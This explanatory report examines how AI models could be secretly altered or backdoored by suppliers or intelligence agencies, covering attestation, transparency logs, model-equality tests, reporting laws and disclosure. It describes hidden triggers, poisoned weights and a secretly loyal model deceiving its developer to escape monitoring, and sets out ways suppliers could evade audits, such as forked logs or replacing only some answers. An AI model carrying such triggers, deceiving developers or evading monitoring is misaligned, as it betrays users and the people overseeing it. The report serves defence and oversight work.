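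Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations have a dedicated team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. A certification body could compare models from several developers, and if the government funded it, it would not depend on any of them for income. But it would need access to some of the most valuable files in the industry, and spies would try to steal them. It would also have to look for new kinds of attack, and its approval would not guarantee that a model had no hidden behaviour. Juniper's firewalls were certified and still contained a backdoor.

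American intelligence agencies have much of the relevant expertise, as TrojAI shows, and a strong interest in keeping foreign backdoors out of their own government's systems. They have less reason to reveal an American backdoor in a product sold abroad. The NSA had the same conflict when it helped write the standard that contained Dual_EC. A foreign government that uses an American hosted model therefore needs its own testers, but without the model's files they can run only black-box tests.

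## Checking which model and software are running

A customer who can only send prompts to a hosted model can still check some of the supplier's claims. The supplier can provide evidence of which software and weights handled a request while keeping the weights private. This evidence comes from a chain of checks that runs from the developer's finished model to the computer that answers the user.

### From stored weights to a running server

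The developer first signs the weights. A large model comes as many files, so the signature covers a list of their hashes. The list also shows if a file is missing.

A provenance record is a signed statement of what went into a file and which machine produced it. For a model, it can include hashes of the training data, the training code and any base model the developer started from. A company can use these records to reject weights from an unknown machine, or to find every product built on a base model that later turns out to be poisoned. But a record is only as reliable as the system that writes it, and SolarWinds' build server would probably have issued a normal-looking record for the altered program.

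A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same file. Programmers have to remove details that vary between builds, such as the time of the build, which many tools store in the finished program. Outsiders can then build the program themselves and compare hashes. This rarely works for a large model's weights, because repeating a training run seldom produces the same weights.

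A transparency log is a public list of every released version. The supplier can add entries but cannot change old ones unnoticed. In the usual design, a computer hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any old entry changes this final hash. A log with a million entries has about 20 layers, so the supplier can prove that a version is in the log by sending about 20 hashes, which the user's device uses to recalculate the final one.

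Remote attestation lets a user's device check that a server is running software listed in the log. As the server starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. A chip signs these hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified, and the signed report includes an encryption key that belongs to that server alone. If the signature is valid and the hashes appear in the log, the user's device encrypts the request with the server's key. The report is evidence of which model is running only if the hashes also cover the weights and any adapters.

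| Check | Attack it stops | Who users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed weights | Someone swaps files in storage or during download | The holder of the signing key, and everyone who shaped the model before signing |
| Provenance record | Someone passes off a file from an unapproved machine or base model | The people and machines that write the record |
| Reproducible build | Someone alters a program while building it | The authors of the source code and build tools |
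| Transparency log | The supplier secretly gives one customer a different version | Outsiders who watch the log and examine new versions |
| Remote attestation | A server runs something other than the listed version | The chip's maker, and anyone with physical access to the server |

### A special version for one user

Suppose a company whose chatbot has all these checks receives a secret order to copy one customer's messages. Its engineers write a version of the serving software that copies those messages, and the company signs it. The signature check passes because the company holds the real key, whereas Flame's makers had to forge Microsoft's signature.

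The log is harder to get around. The special version's hash matches no entry in the log, so the customer's device sends nothing. If the company adds the version to the log, the device will accept it, but anyone watching the log will see an unannounced release and can ask for the file.

The company could instead show this customer a false log with one extra entry. The false log's final hash would differ from the one everyone else sees, and the company would have to keep the customer on that log permanently, because it could never prove that one log continued the other. This trick works unless devices or independent monitors compare final hashes.

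Another way is to change the app that does the checking. The same company often writes both the app and the serving software, so it could send this customer an app that ignores the log. Similarly, the San Bernardino order would have required Apple to make signed software for a single phone. To guard against this, the app needs its own log, which the device must check before installing an update.

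The company could also release a bad version to everyone. For example, it could add software that copies any message mentioning a certain project, list that version in the log and run it on every server. All the checks would pass, because they prove only that the running system matches the published one, not that the published one is clean. Outsiders who can examine the software might find the copying rule, but a trigger hidden in the weights would be much harder to find.

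The checks still make the agency's job riskier, because it has to put its change where researchers can get a copy and the log preserves the evidence.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the user's device sends a request only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public log. The servers have no remote login and no general-purpose logging, and they delete the user's data after answering.

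Apple also tries to stop anyone from directing a chosen person's requests to a particular server. Requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. Each request carries a single-use pass that Apple signs without being able to link it to the user. The device encrypts the request for only a small group of servers. If Apple had 10,000 servers and devices encrypted each request for 50 of them, a spy who controlled one server could decrypt at most about 1 request in 200 and could not choose whose. This would be hard to copy in an ordinary chatbot, which ties each request to an account. Even in PCC, a bad software release could search requests for a person's name.

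Outsiders can download the software for each release, check the log's consistency and run a version of the server on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. Apple has published the source code of some components and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. The research tools come with demonstration models, so they are better suited for checking the software than for checking the weights that answer real users. Apple can take up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the files, so a bad release could run for that long before any outsider examined it.

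In 2026 a researcher used these tools to find a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how a program that prepares each server at startup could write files where it should not. In the research environment, this let the researcher redirect records of the server's AI activity to an outside machine. In the published code, the function that should have checked the server's configuration was empty. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. Attestation alone would not have warned users, because the faulty program was Apple's own published software. The attacker had to supply the server's configuration. Few outsiders could do that, but a company acting under an order might. Apple commissions an independent audit of its controls over the system that sets up these servers.

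A more basic weakness is that Apple makes the chips, the server software and the device that checks them. According to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. PCC protects well against a rogue employee or a hacker who breaks into one server, but less well against a secret order to Apple, because Apple could in principle certify a server that sends false reports about its software.

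Apple partly addressed this in June 2026, when it extended PCC to servers in Google's data centers that use chips from Intel, Nvidia and Google. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the evidence for any component that could leak user data now depends on keys from at least two independent vendors. A forger would therefore need to defeat at least two vendors' protections. Apple also keeps its own tamper-evident list of the hardware instead of relying on Google's attestation (InfoQ, 2026), and some of the underlying software that Google Cloud helped develop is open source. But Apple still decides which software its devices accept, and all four companies are American, so one government could send orders to all of them. Apple also planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so the earliest users did not have all of them.

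### Physical attacks on protected hardware

Attestation works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key. In 2025, academic researchers attacked some of the Intel and AMD processors used in protected cloud services. They connected inexpensive equipment between a server's processor and its memory, then watched or altered the data passing through. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can send a report that lists approved software while the server runs something else, and a user's device may be unable to detect the difference.

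These attacks require someone to open the server, and chipmakers generally do not promise protection against that. This limit is reasonable for a customer worried about remote hackers, but it is serious if the likely attacker is an agency that can send staff to a data center or order the owner to let them in.

Apple designed PCC to resist physical attacks. It takes detailed images of the components before sealing each of its own servers, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when the servers arrive. An agency might still compromise one server despite these safeguards, but the way PCC distributes requests makes a single server much less useful for spying on a particular person.

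### What other providers offered in 2026

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic, sends requests through other companies' relays and has had outside auditors review the system. But at launch, Google's own systems checked each server's attestation and gave those that passed a key that users' devices would accept. Outsiders could not confirm that a server was running a listed program. Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence, partly because of the threat of "undiscoverable modification of the system".

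Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI introduced its version of private inference in September 2026 and began testing it with a few business customers in November. The system processes prompts and answers in isolated hardware that OpenAI is not supposed to be able to see into. OpenAI has not announced a date for a wider release. Anthropic has published a paper on the same idea. As far as is publicly known, neither company offers these protections to ordinary users of its chatbot.

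The Canadian company Cohere offers protected processing to businesses that rent their own copy of its model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish all the serving software so that auditors can check that it does not record or leak data. Until Cohere publishes the software, a customer may be able to confirm which program is running without knowing what the program does.

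Some smaller services, including Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, advertise protected hardware as their main attraction, but *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and waited for someone to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs only protected models. Three companies are a very small sample, and a secret can leak from the ordinary computers around a protected machine, though customers lose their privacy in that case too.

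The slowdown from this protection seems manageable. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with 64 requests at a time. Turning on the protection reduced its output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, a drop of less than 3%.

Preventing abuse may be a bigger obstacle, because suppliers normally read messages to do so. OpenAI's answer is a separate component that looks for misuse in requests without keeping customers' data at OpenAI. Customers would need to know what this component searches for and where it sends its alerts, since an agency could misuse it like any other filter.

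### Testing a hosted model for substitution

Without attestation, outsiders can only judge from the model's answers whether a supplier is running the model it advertises. Asking the model for its name is unreliable, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different name.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the hosted service and to a reference copy of the model, several times each. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions where they have the same token. The test then calculates

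D = (average similarity among reference answers) + (average similarity among hosted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, D should be close to zero. For example, suppose a prompt can only be answered "yes" or "no", and the reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time while the hosted model does so 60% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two hosted answers with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and a hosted answer with probability 0.58. So D = 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. The test raises an alarm if D is larger than chance would plausibly produce with identical models.

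In the main trials, models continued each of 25 short Wikipedia passages an average of 10 times, writing up to 50 tokens each time. The trials compared five open-weight models with altered versions that either stored the weights less precisely or added a hidden statistical mark to the text. When set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically caught an altered version about three times in four.

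The test could also detect retraining. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on programming examples, its answers to the unrelated Wikipedia prompts changed enough for the test to detect the retraining more than half the time. This is encouraging, but nobody had tried to hide the change, and a small edit like those Lazarus makes would leave much less evidence.

The researchers then tested 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than $1. One company's version differed from the original about as much as a different model would. The test could not show whether a company had made its model cheaper to run, configured it badly or changed it for some other reason.

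A supplier can evade the test by replacing only some answers, because D is proportional to the square of the share replaced. In the yes-or-no example, replacing 20% of the answers reduces D from 0.18 to 0.0072. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers from large Llama models with answers from less precise copies, the test did no better than chance. It also did poorly on the smaller models they tested, even when every answer came from the altered copy.

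Replacing the model for one account would not affect anyone else's tests. A customer who suspects this could use the same method, without the model's weights, to compare their account with one opened under another name. This might catch a completely different model, but it would be almost useless against one that behaves differently in one request per thousand, because D would be a million times smaller.

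The supplier might also recognize the test, since ordinary customers rarely send the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by sending each prompt to the hosted model only once. The test then ranks the answer among several from the reference model. If the models are the same, the hosted answers should be spread evenly across the ranks. If they cluster near one end, the models probably differ.

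Researchers are also testing companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test using 16 models from 10 families. The test is meant to identify which model is answering and, when a reseller mixes two models, to estimate the share of answers from each.

### Innocent differences and checks against the original weights

Two unaltered copies of a model can give different answers even with the same random choices. Computers round each calculation to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits of precision, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first and then adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Different chips and programs add in different orders, and the order can also change on the same server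 when it handles more users at once.

These differences rarely change a token, but one changed token can alter everything after it. *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing only the number of requests handled together led five models to choose a different token between about 0.3% and 1.3% of the time. At 0.5% per token, a 300-token answer would stay the same only about 22% of the time. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosting services with random choice turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

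Suppliers also store weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. This changes the model's hash and some of its answers, so a harmless change can look like tampering. A buyer can make this mistake less likely by asking the supplier what precision it uses and testing against a reference copy with the same precision.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive method, in which the tester compares each token with the original model's prediction, allowing for small rounding differences. A program normally chooses tokens using random numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. Here, the supplier and the tester use the same seed, which leaves the supplier very little freedom in what it can output. The method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC above 0.999, using at most 300 tokens.

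The tester can check an answer without generating it all again. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains how to feed the original prompt and answer into the reference model and check every position at once, so an early mismatch doesn't invalidate the later comparisons. The method is meant to catch someone hiding stolen weights in a model's answers. Even a few unexplained mismatches matter because, with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each mismatched token could carry up to about 17 bits of hidden data.

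Suppliers could also remove much of the innocent variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates text normally, replays it under fixed conditions and redoes any part that does not match. Removing that variation would make an unexplained mismatch much more suspicious.

For a model with private weights, the supplier would have to give an auditor a reference copy or run one in protected hardware. If customers agreed to share the answers they received, the auditor could check a random sample against the reference copy. This could catch a supplier that gave some customers a different model. But if the reference copy already contained a backdoor, it would produce the same harmful output when the trigger appeared, and the check would pass.

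## Who must be told about a compromise

A supplier that discovers an altered model on its servers, or a tool copying customers' messages, may be the only party besides the intruder that knows. Its legal duties depend on who is responsible. Several laws require it to report a break-in by a foreign agency, though under most the duty is triggered by harm rather than tampering. If its own government ordered the change, the law usually forbids the supplier to tell anyone. If an agency found a flaw in a model and kept it secret, the supplier won't know about it.

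### When a foreign agency breaks in

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The experts who drafted the detailed rules expected them to apply to only about 5–15 companies.

Under the act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident must directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A backdoor that nobody has triggered has not yet done any of these things. Secretly reading users' conversations fits the definition more easily, because it could violate their right to privacy.

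Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose text appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

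The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. It covers breaches that the model's "involvement" led to, which fits an attack by a model better than an attack on one. But the code also lists weight theft as a breach, and a thief can steal weights without any help from the model. The code is therefore better read as also requiring a report when an intruder alters the weights, even before anyone is hurt. It is less clear that the act itself requires this report, since its definition requires harm.

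The deadlines start on the day the developer learns of its model's involvement, so they never start if a spy goes unnoticed. In the Hugging Face case, a five-day deadline for OpenAI would have started only a week after the attack ended, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers tampering more directly. Since September 11, 2026, makers of connected products, including software, have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in a product or that a severe incident has affected its security. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available if the problem is a flaw, or within a month of the fuller notice if it is an incident. An incident counts as severe if it could damage the product's ability to protect important data or functions, even if it hasn't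 yet done so.

A poisoned coding model inside a program that users install would probably meet this test. But the act covers remote computing only when an installed product depends on it, so a chatbot that people use only through a web browser is probably not covered.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report unauthorized modification of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Stolen files and sabotaged code would not count. A secretly loyal model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring might count under another clause, if its behavior showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline but similar definitions.

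| Law | First report due | Does a hidden change to the weights count before it hurts anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | 2–15 days under the code | Probably under the code, doubtful under the act |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | Probably, if the model is part of an installed product |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Usually not |
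| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Usually not |

If the intruder only read conversations, the most useful law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies to inform affected users, but reports under the AI Act and SB 53 go to officials, so a customer might never hear about them.

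Some of this secrecy is sensible. Investigators may want to watch an intruder before closing the way in, and an early announcement could reveal an unrepaired flaw to other hackers. Under American stock-market rules, a listed company must announce a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the attorney general can delay the announcement if it would endanger national security or public safety.

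The AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, and the Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exemption for products. Neither law therefore covers a model made only for a defense ministry. A public chatbot remains covered even when a spy breaks into it, because its normal purpose hasn't changed.

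The AI Act also leaves EU countries' powers over national security untouched, whoever exercises them. A European agency, unlike an American or Chinese one, could therefore argue that its secret operation inside a supplier is outside the AI Office's authority. Nobody has tested that argument in public, and Verfassungsblog warns that the act's treatment of national security adds to legal uncertainty.

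### When the home government orders the change

Laws about break-ins are little help when a government orders a supplier to change its own model, because the change is not an unauthorized modification. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

The EU code comes closest to requiring disclosure. Before releasing a model, a developer must send the AI Office a report that describes the versions it offers and includes the system prompt. If the developer then makes a deliberate change that materially undermines its case that the model is safe enough, it must update the report before releasing the change. A hidden instruction to every user might count as such a change, but a modified copy for one customer probably would not, because the code is about large-scale risks.

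The developer may also black out parts of the report if it is subject to national security laws that require this. The exception isn't limited to European laws, so an American secrecy order would be enough.

The exception for incident reports is narrower, since only other EU laws justify leaving something out. If a change ordered by the US government caused a serious incident in Europe, an American developer might have to choose between following the code and obeying the order. It would probably obey the order, because the code is voluntary.

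### What companies may publish

American companies under secrecy orders may still publish rough counts of the surveillance orders and national security letters they receive. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* offers four formats for reporting these counts.

| Size of each band | Published | What the company counts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Twice a year | Letters, orders for the content of messages, and orders for other records, separately | 180 days for orders, none for letters |
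| 500 | Twice a year | The same three categories | The same |
| 250 | Twice a year | Everything together | None |
| 100 | Once a year | Everything together | One year |

In each format, the company also reports the number of accounts or other identifiers targeted as a band. In the first two formats, it must leave out orders for a new product or service until 540 days after it receives them.

OpenAI reports demands in bands of 250. For July to December 2025, it reported 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts. Anthropic uses bands of 100 and waits a year before reporting, so the latest period in its report on the second half of 2025 is calendar year 2024. For that year, it reported 0–99 demands targeting 0–99 accounts.

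Both are in the lowest band, so OpenAI could have received anywhere from 0 to 249 demands. A company that has never received one is under no secrecy order and can say so. But if it reported "none" one year and "0–249" the next, readers would know that it had received a demand, so it has a reason to publish a band even when the number is zero.

The counts of ordinary requests, mostly from police, are exact and much more informative.

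| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details and similar records | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content, such as chats | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Both main categories grew about elevenfold in 18 months, according to OpenAI's reports and the latest totals on its *Trust & transparency* page. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content.

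Anthropic reported far fewer requests, with none in the first half of 2025, then two for content and 20 for other records in the second half. It handed over data for both content requests but only seven of the others. Anthropic notifies affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

None of these figures would reveal an order to alter a model. The ordinary tables count requests for data. The national security bands count orders regardless of what they require, so an order to rewrite the system prompt for millions of people would add one to the total, just like an order for one person's chats. Neither voluntary help nor a British technical capability notice would appear in the figures.

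The law allows the government and a company to agree on another way of publishing. For example, they could add a yearly statement of whether any order had required the company to change a model. A "no" would reassure customers, but the government would probably object that the first year without a "no" would alert the people it was watching.

### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to send that signal without permission by publishing a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have not received a certain kind of secret order. If a company stops making the statement, readers who notice can infer that it may have received one. The name comes from the canaries that miners once carried to detect poisonous gas.

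In its transparency report for 2014, Reddit said it had never received a national security letter or any other classified request for user information. It left that statement out of its next report. Asked why, chief executive Steve Huffman wrote that he had been advised not to say anything either way.

Canaries rest on the legal theory that the US government can order a company to stay silent but cannot force it to lie. The First Amendment limits compelled speech, and a false canary could also deceive customers. The obvious counterargument is that a secrecy order forbids disclosure by any method, including a prearranged silence. No American court is publicly known to have decided the point. In 2023 a federal appeals court refused to let Twitter publish exact counts of its national security demands, so companies should not expect much sympathy from courts for a device meant to get around the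 reporting bands.

The law is clearer in some other countries. In 2015, Australia made it a crime to reveal that a warrant for a journalist's phone and internet records exists, or that one does not, which rules out a warrant canary for those warrants.

Canaries are also hard to interpret. A statement can disappear because of an order, a cautious new lawyer or a careless web editor. An AI supplier could make its canary more useful by limiting it to orders that require changing a model, but withdrawing it would then be riskier. Apple's withdrawal of a security feature in Britain was a clearer signal than a missing canary.

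### The case for secrecy

The government's strongest argument is that an operation stops working once its target hears about it. A terrorist who learns that a chatbot company is copying some accounts will use another service. Even the total number of orders can help targets if the service is small. If a new app with 500 users reports its first order, each user has good reason to worry, and a guilty one will leave. This explains the 540-day wait for new services.

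Disclosure can also expose methods that agencies use elsewhere, and it may embarrass a company that obeyed a lawful order and could not publicly defend itself. These are good reasons to withhold a target's name and the technical details, in some cases for many years.

They are much weaker reasons to hide what kind of power the government is using. People knew that police could tap phones, though not whose, and wiretaps still worked. If the surveillance court decided that a company could be made to retrain a model, publishing that legal conclusion would let Congress and foreign customers respond without identifying anyone. In the Apple case, the British home secretary could not show the tribunal that earlier disclosures had done any damage.

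### When an agency finds a flaw and keeps it

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to reveal security flaws. It published the current rules in 2017. An agency that discovers an undisclosed flaw must submit it to a board of officials from ten departments and agencies, including the NSA, the CIA and the departments of Commerce and Homeland Security. The other agencies have five business days to claim an interest. The board then weighs the risk to people who use the flawed product against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations, and considers the effects on business and foreign relations.

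If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If the board chooses to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. But an agency that bought a flaw from a contractor may have agreed not to reveal it, and the rules let such agreements limit disclosure. The NSA, one of the agencies with the most to gain from keeping flaws secret, also runs the board's secretariat.

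Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to a document that Senator Ron Wyden released. Ten of those flaws had first come up for review in earlier years. The government didn't publish how many it kept secret, so readers can infer little from the 39 disclosures about how often it chooses secrecy.

People who favor keeping flaws secret argue that agencies need them to spy on well-protected targets, and that fixing one does little for security if many others remain. Supporters of disclosure point to EternalBlue, a tool the NSA used for years to exploit a flaw in Windows. Hackers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. The next month, North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals even though Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March.

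The main factual disagreement is about how soon someone else finds the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical collection within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15–20%. If the rate stayed constant, the chance of rediscovery within five years would be about 25% by the first estimate and at least 56% by the second. Both estimates predate AI models that search for flaws, so the current rate is probably higher.

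### Does a flaw in the weights count?

A flaw in vLLM or another program that runs models is an ordinary software flaw, so the VEP would cover it. The 2017 rules were not written with model weights in mind, but a hidden trigger that makes a model run an attacker's commands is a weakness in a computer system by any reasonable definition. If an agency finds such a trigger, the board should review it. No public record shows that any agency has submitted such a flaw.

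Jailbreaks are less clearly covered, because the rules exclude misuse of a product's available features, and an agency could argue that a clever prompt is such misuse. A backdoor that the agency planted itself is a bigger gap, because the process covers flaws that agencies discover, and the agency could say that it did not discover a flaw it created.

Suppose the NSA finds a trigger in a popular Chinese open-weight model that the Chinese army uses. Keeping it secret might give the NSA a way into the army's computers, but thousands of American companies may be running the same model. Disclosure would protect them less than a normal software repair would, because the developer might need to retrain the model, nobody can recall the copies, and publishing the trigger would let anyone use it. The agency could reduce that last danger by privately warning major users first, but a warning to enough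 companies would probably reach China.

Agencies may soon find more weaknesses of this kind, because a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their models. OpenAI agreed to let the government assess its models before release, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*. Such tests can make models safer only if the testers tell the developer what they find.

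The EU's Cyber Resilience Act creates a similar conflict, because its reporting rules mean officials can learn of an unrepaired flaw within 24 hours. In 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned that governments might use such reports for spying and that hackers might steal them. The final law lets authorities delay passing a report on for security reasons, which reduces the risk of theft more than the risk of government spying.

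### Overseers and whistleblowers

Someone who cannot speak publicly may still be able to tell an official with the right clearance. US law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of Congress fully and currently informed of intelligence activities, including secret ones. The committees can demand documents and cut budgets, but they depend heavily on the agencies for information, and their members cannot tell the public what they learn. In Switzerland, the intelligence service did not tell even the country's ministers about Crypto AG.

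Employees and contractors of US intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern seems credible, and the agency's head then has seven days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president because the Justice Department advised that it did not qualify as an urgent concern. The complaint reached Congress only after the inspector general told the committees that it existed.

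An engineer at an AI company may not be able to use this route unless the company's work makes them an intelligence contractor. The company's lawyers can challenge an order in the surveillance court, but an engineer who disagrees with the lawyers has few safe options.

SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to California's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The protection applies if they reasonably believe the company is breaking the act or creating a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A backdoor aimed at one person would rarely qualify, and the exclusion for lawful federal activity weakens the protection further.

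The EU code treats a ban on retaliation as one sign of a healthy company. The ban covers workers who have reasonable grounds for what they tell the authorities about large-scale risks. The chairs of the group that wrote the code thought this was not enough and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which it did in November 2025. An American employee who used the channel to reveal a secret US order could still face prosecution at home.

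Overseers also need people who can examine a model. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point out that every institution now able to evaluate frontier models for the US government belongs to the executive branch. These institutions have good reason to check models for loyalty to China or to a developer, but little reason to check for loyalty to the president. The executive branch also awards the developers' contracts, including Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each, and controls export licenses for their chips. A developer might therefore bias its model to please officials without being asked.

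They propose an independent technical team that reports to Congress and has legal authority to test the models that government offices use. This would fill a gap, but the team would also need to inspect the serving system and its records to catch a change made only for selected accounts.

In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), OpenAI promises overseers $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that let authorized reviewers examine what an AI system received, produced and did in a government decision. The reviewers, not OpenAI, would control the evidence. This help should make it easier to investigate how agencies use AI. It is less suited to finding out whether an agency has tampered with OpenAI's models, because the reviewers would be relying on the supplier they were investigating. OpenAI also acknowledges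 in its national security principles that it may have a limited view of highly sensitive work.

### A center for sharing warnings

Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up a center where AI developers and government agencies exchange warnings. Its members would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the main cloud companies, and the NSA, FBI, CISA and ODNI. Companies would report incidents and new methods of attack. The agencies would share what they know about particular hackers, previously unknown flaws and operations in progress.

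The White House's AI Action Plan proposes a center with the same name, but that version would serve critical infrastructure companies that use AI, not the developers. Banerjee and Aarne also want legal protection for developers who share details of attacks such as data poisoning, because existing exemptions from antitrust law may not cover this sharing. Developers already exchange some information without the government through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. War on the Rocks describes other proposals for closer contact, including a single federal office to collect information about AI risks.

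The center could be very useful against foreign spies. If a poisoned dataset reached three developers, the first to notice could warn the others before they trained on it, and the NSA might recognize the attacker from an earlier operation. The members could share what they knew quickly and without alerting the attacker.

The center would be a poor place to report an American operation. An engineer who found a backdoor planted by the NSA would be handing the evidence to the NSA, and customers abroad would not be represented. The center would also have trouble with flaws that the government wanted to keep secret. Banerjee and Aarne expect agencies to share unknown flaws in the software that developers depend on, but the VEP allows agencies to withhold them. If an agency stayed silent, developers would need to know whether it had found nothing or had decided not to tell them.
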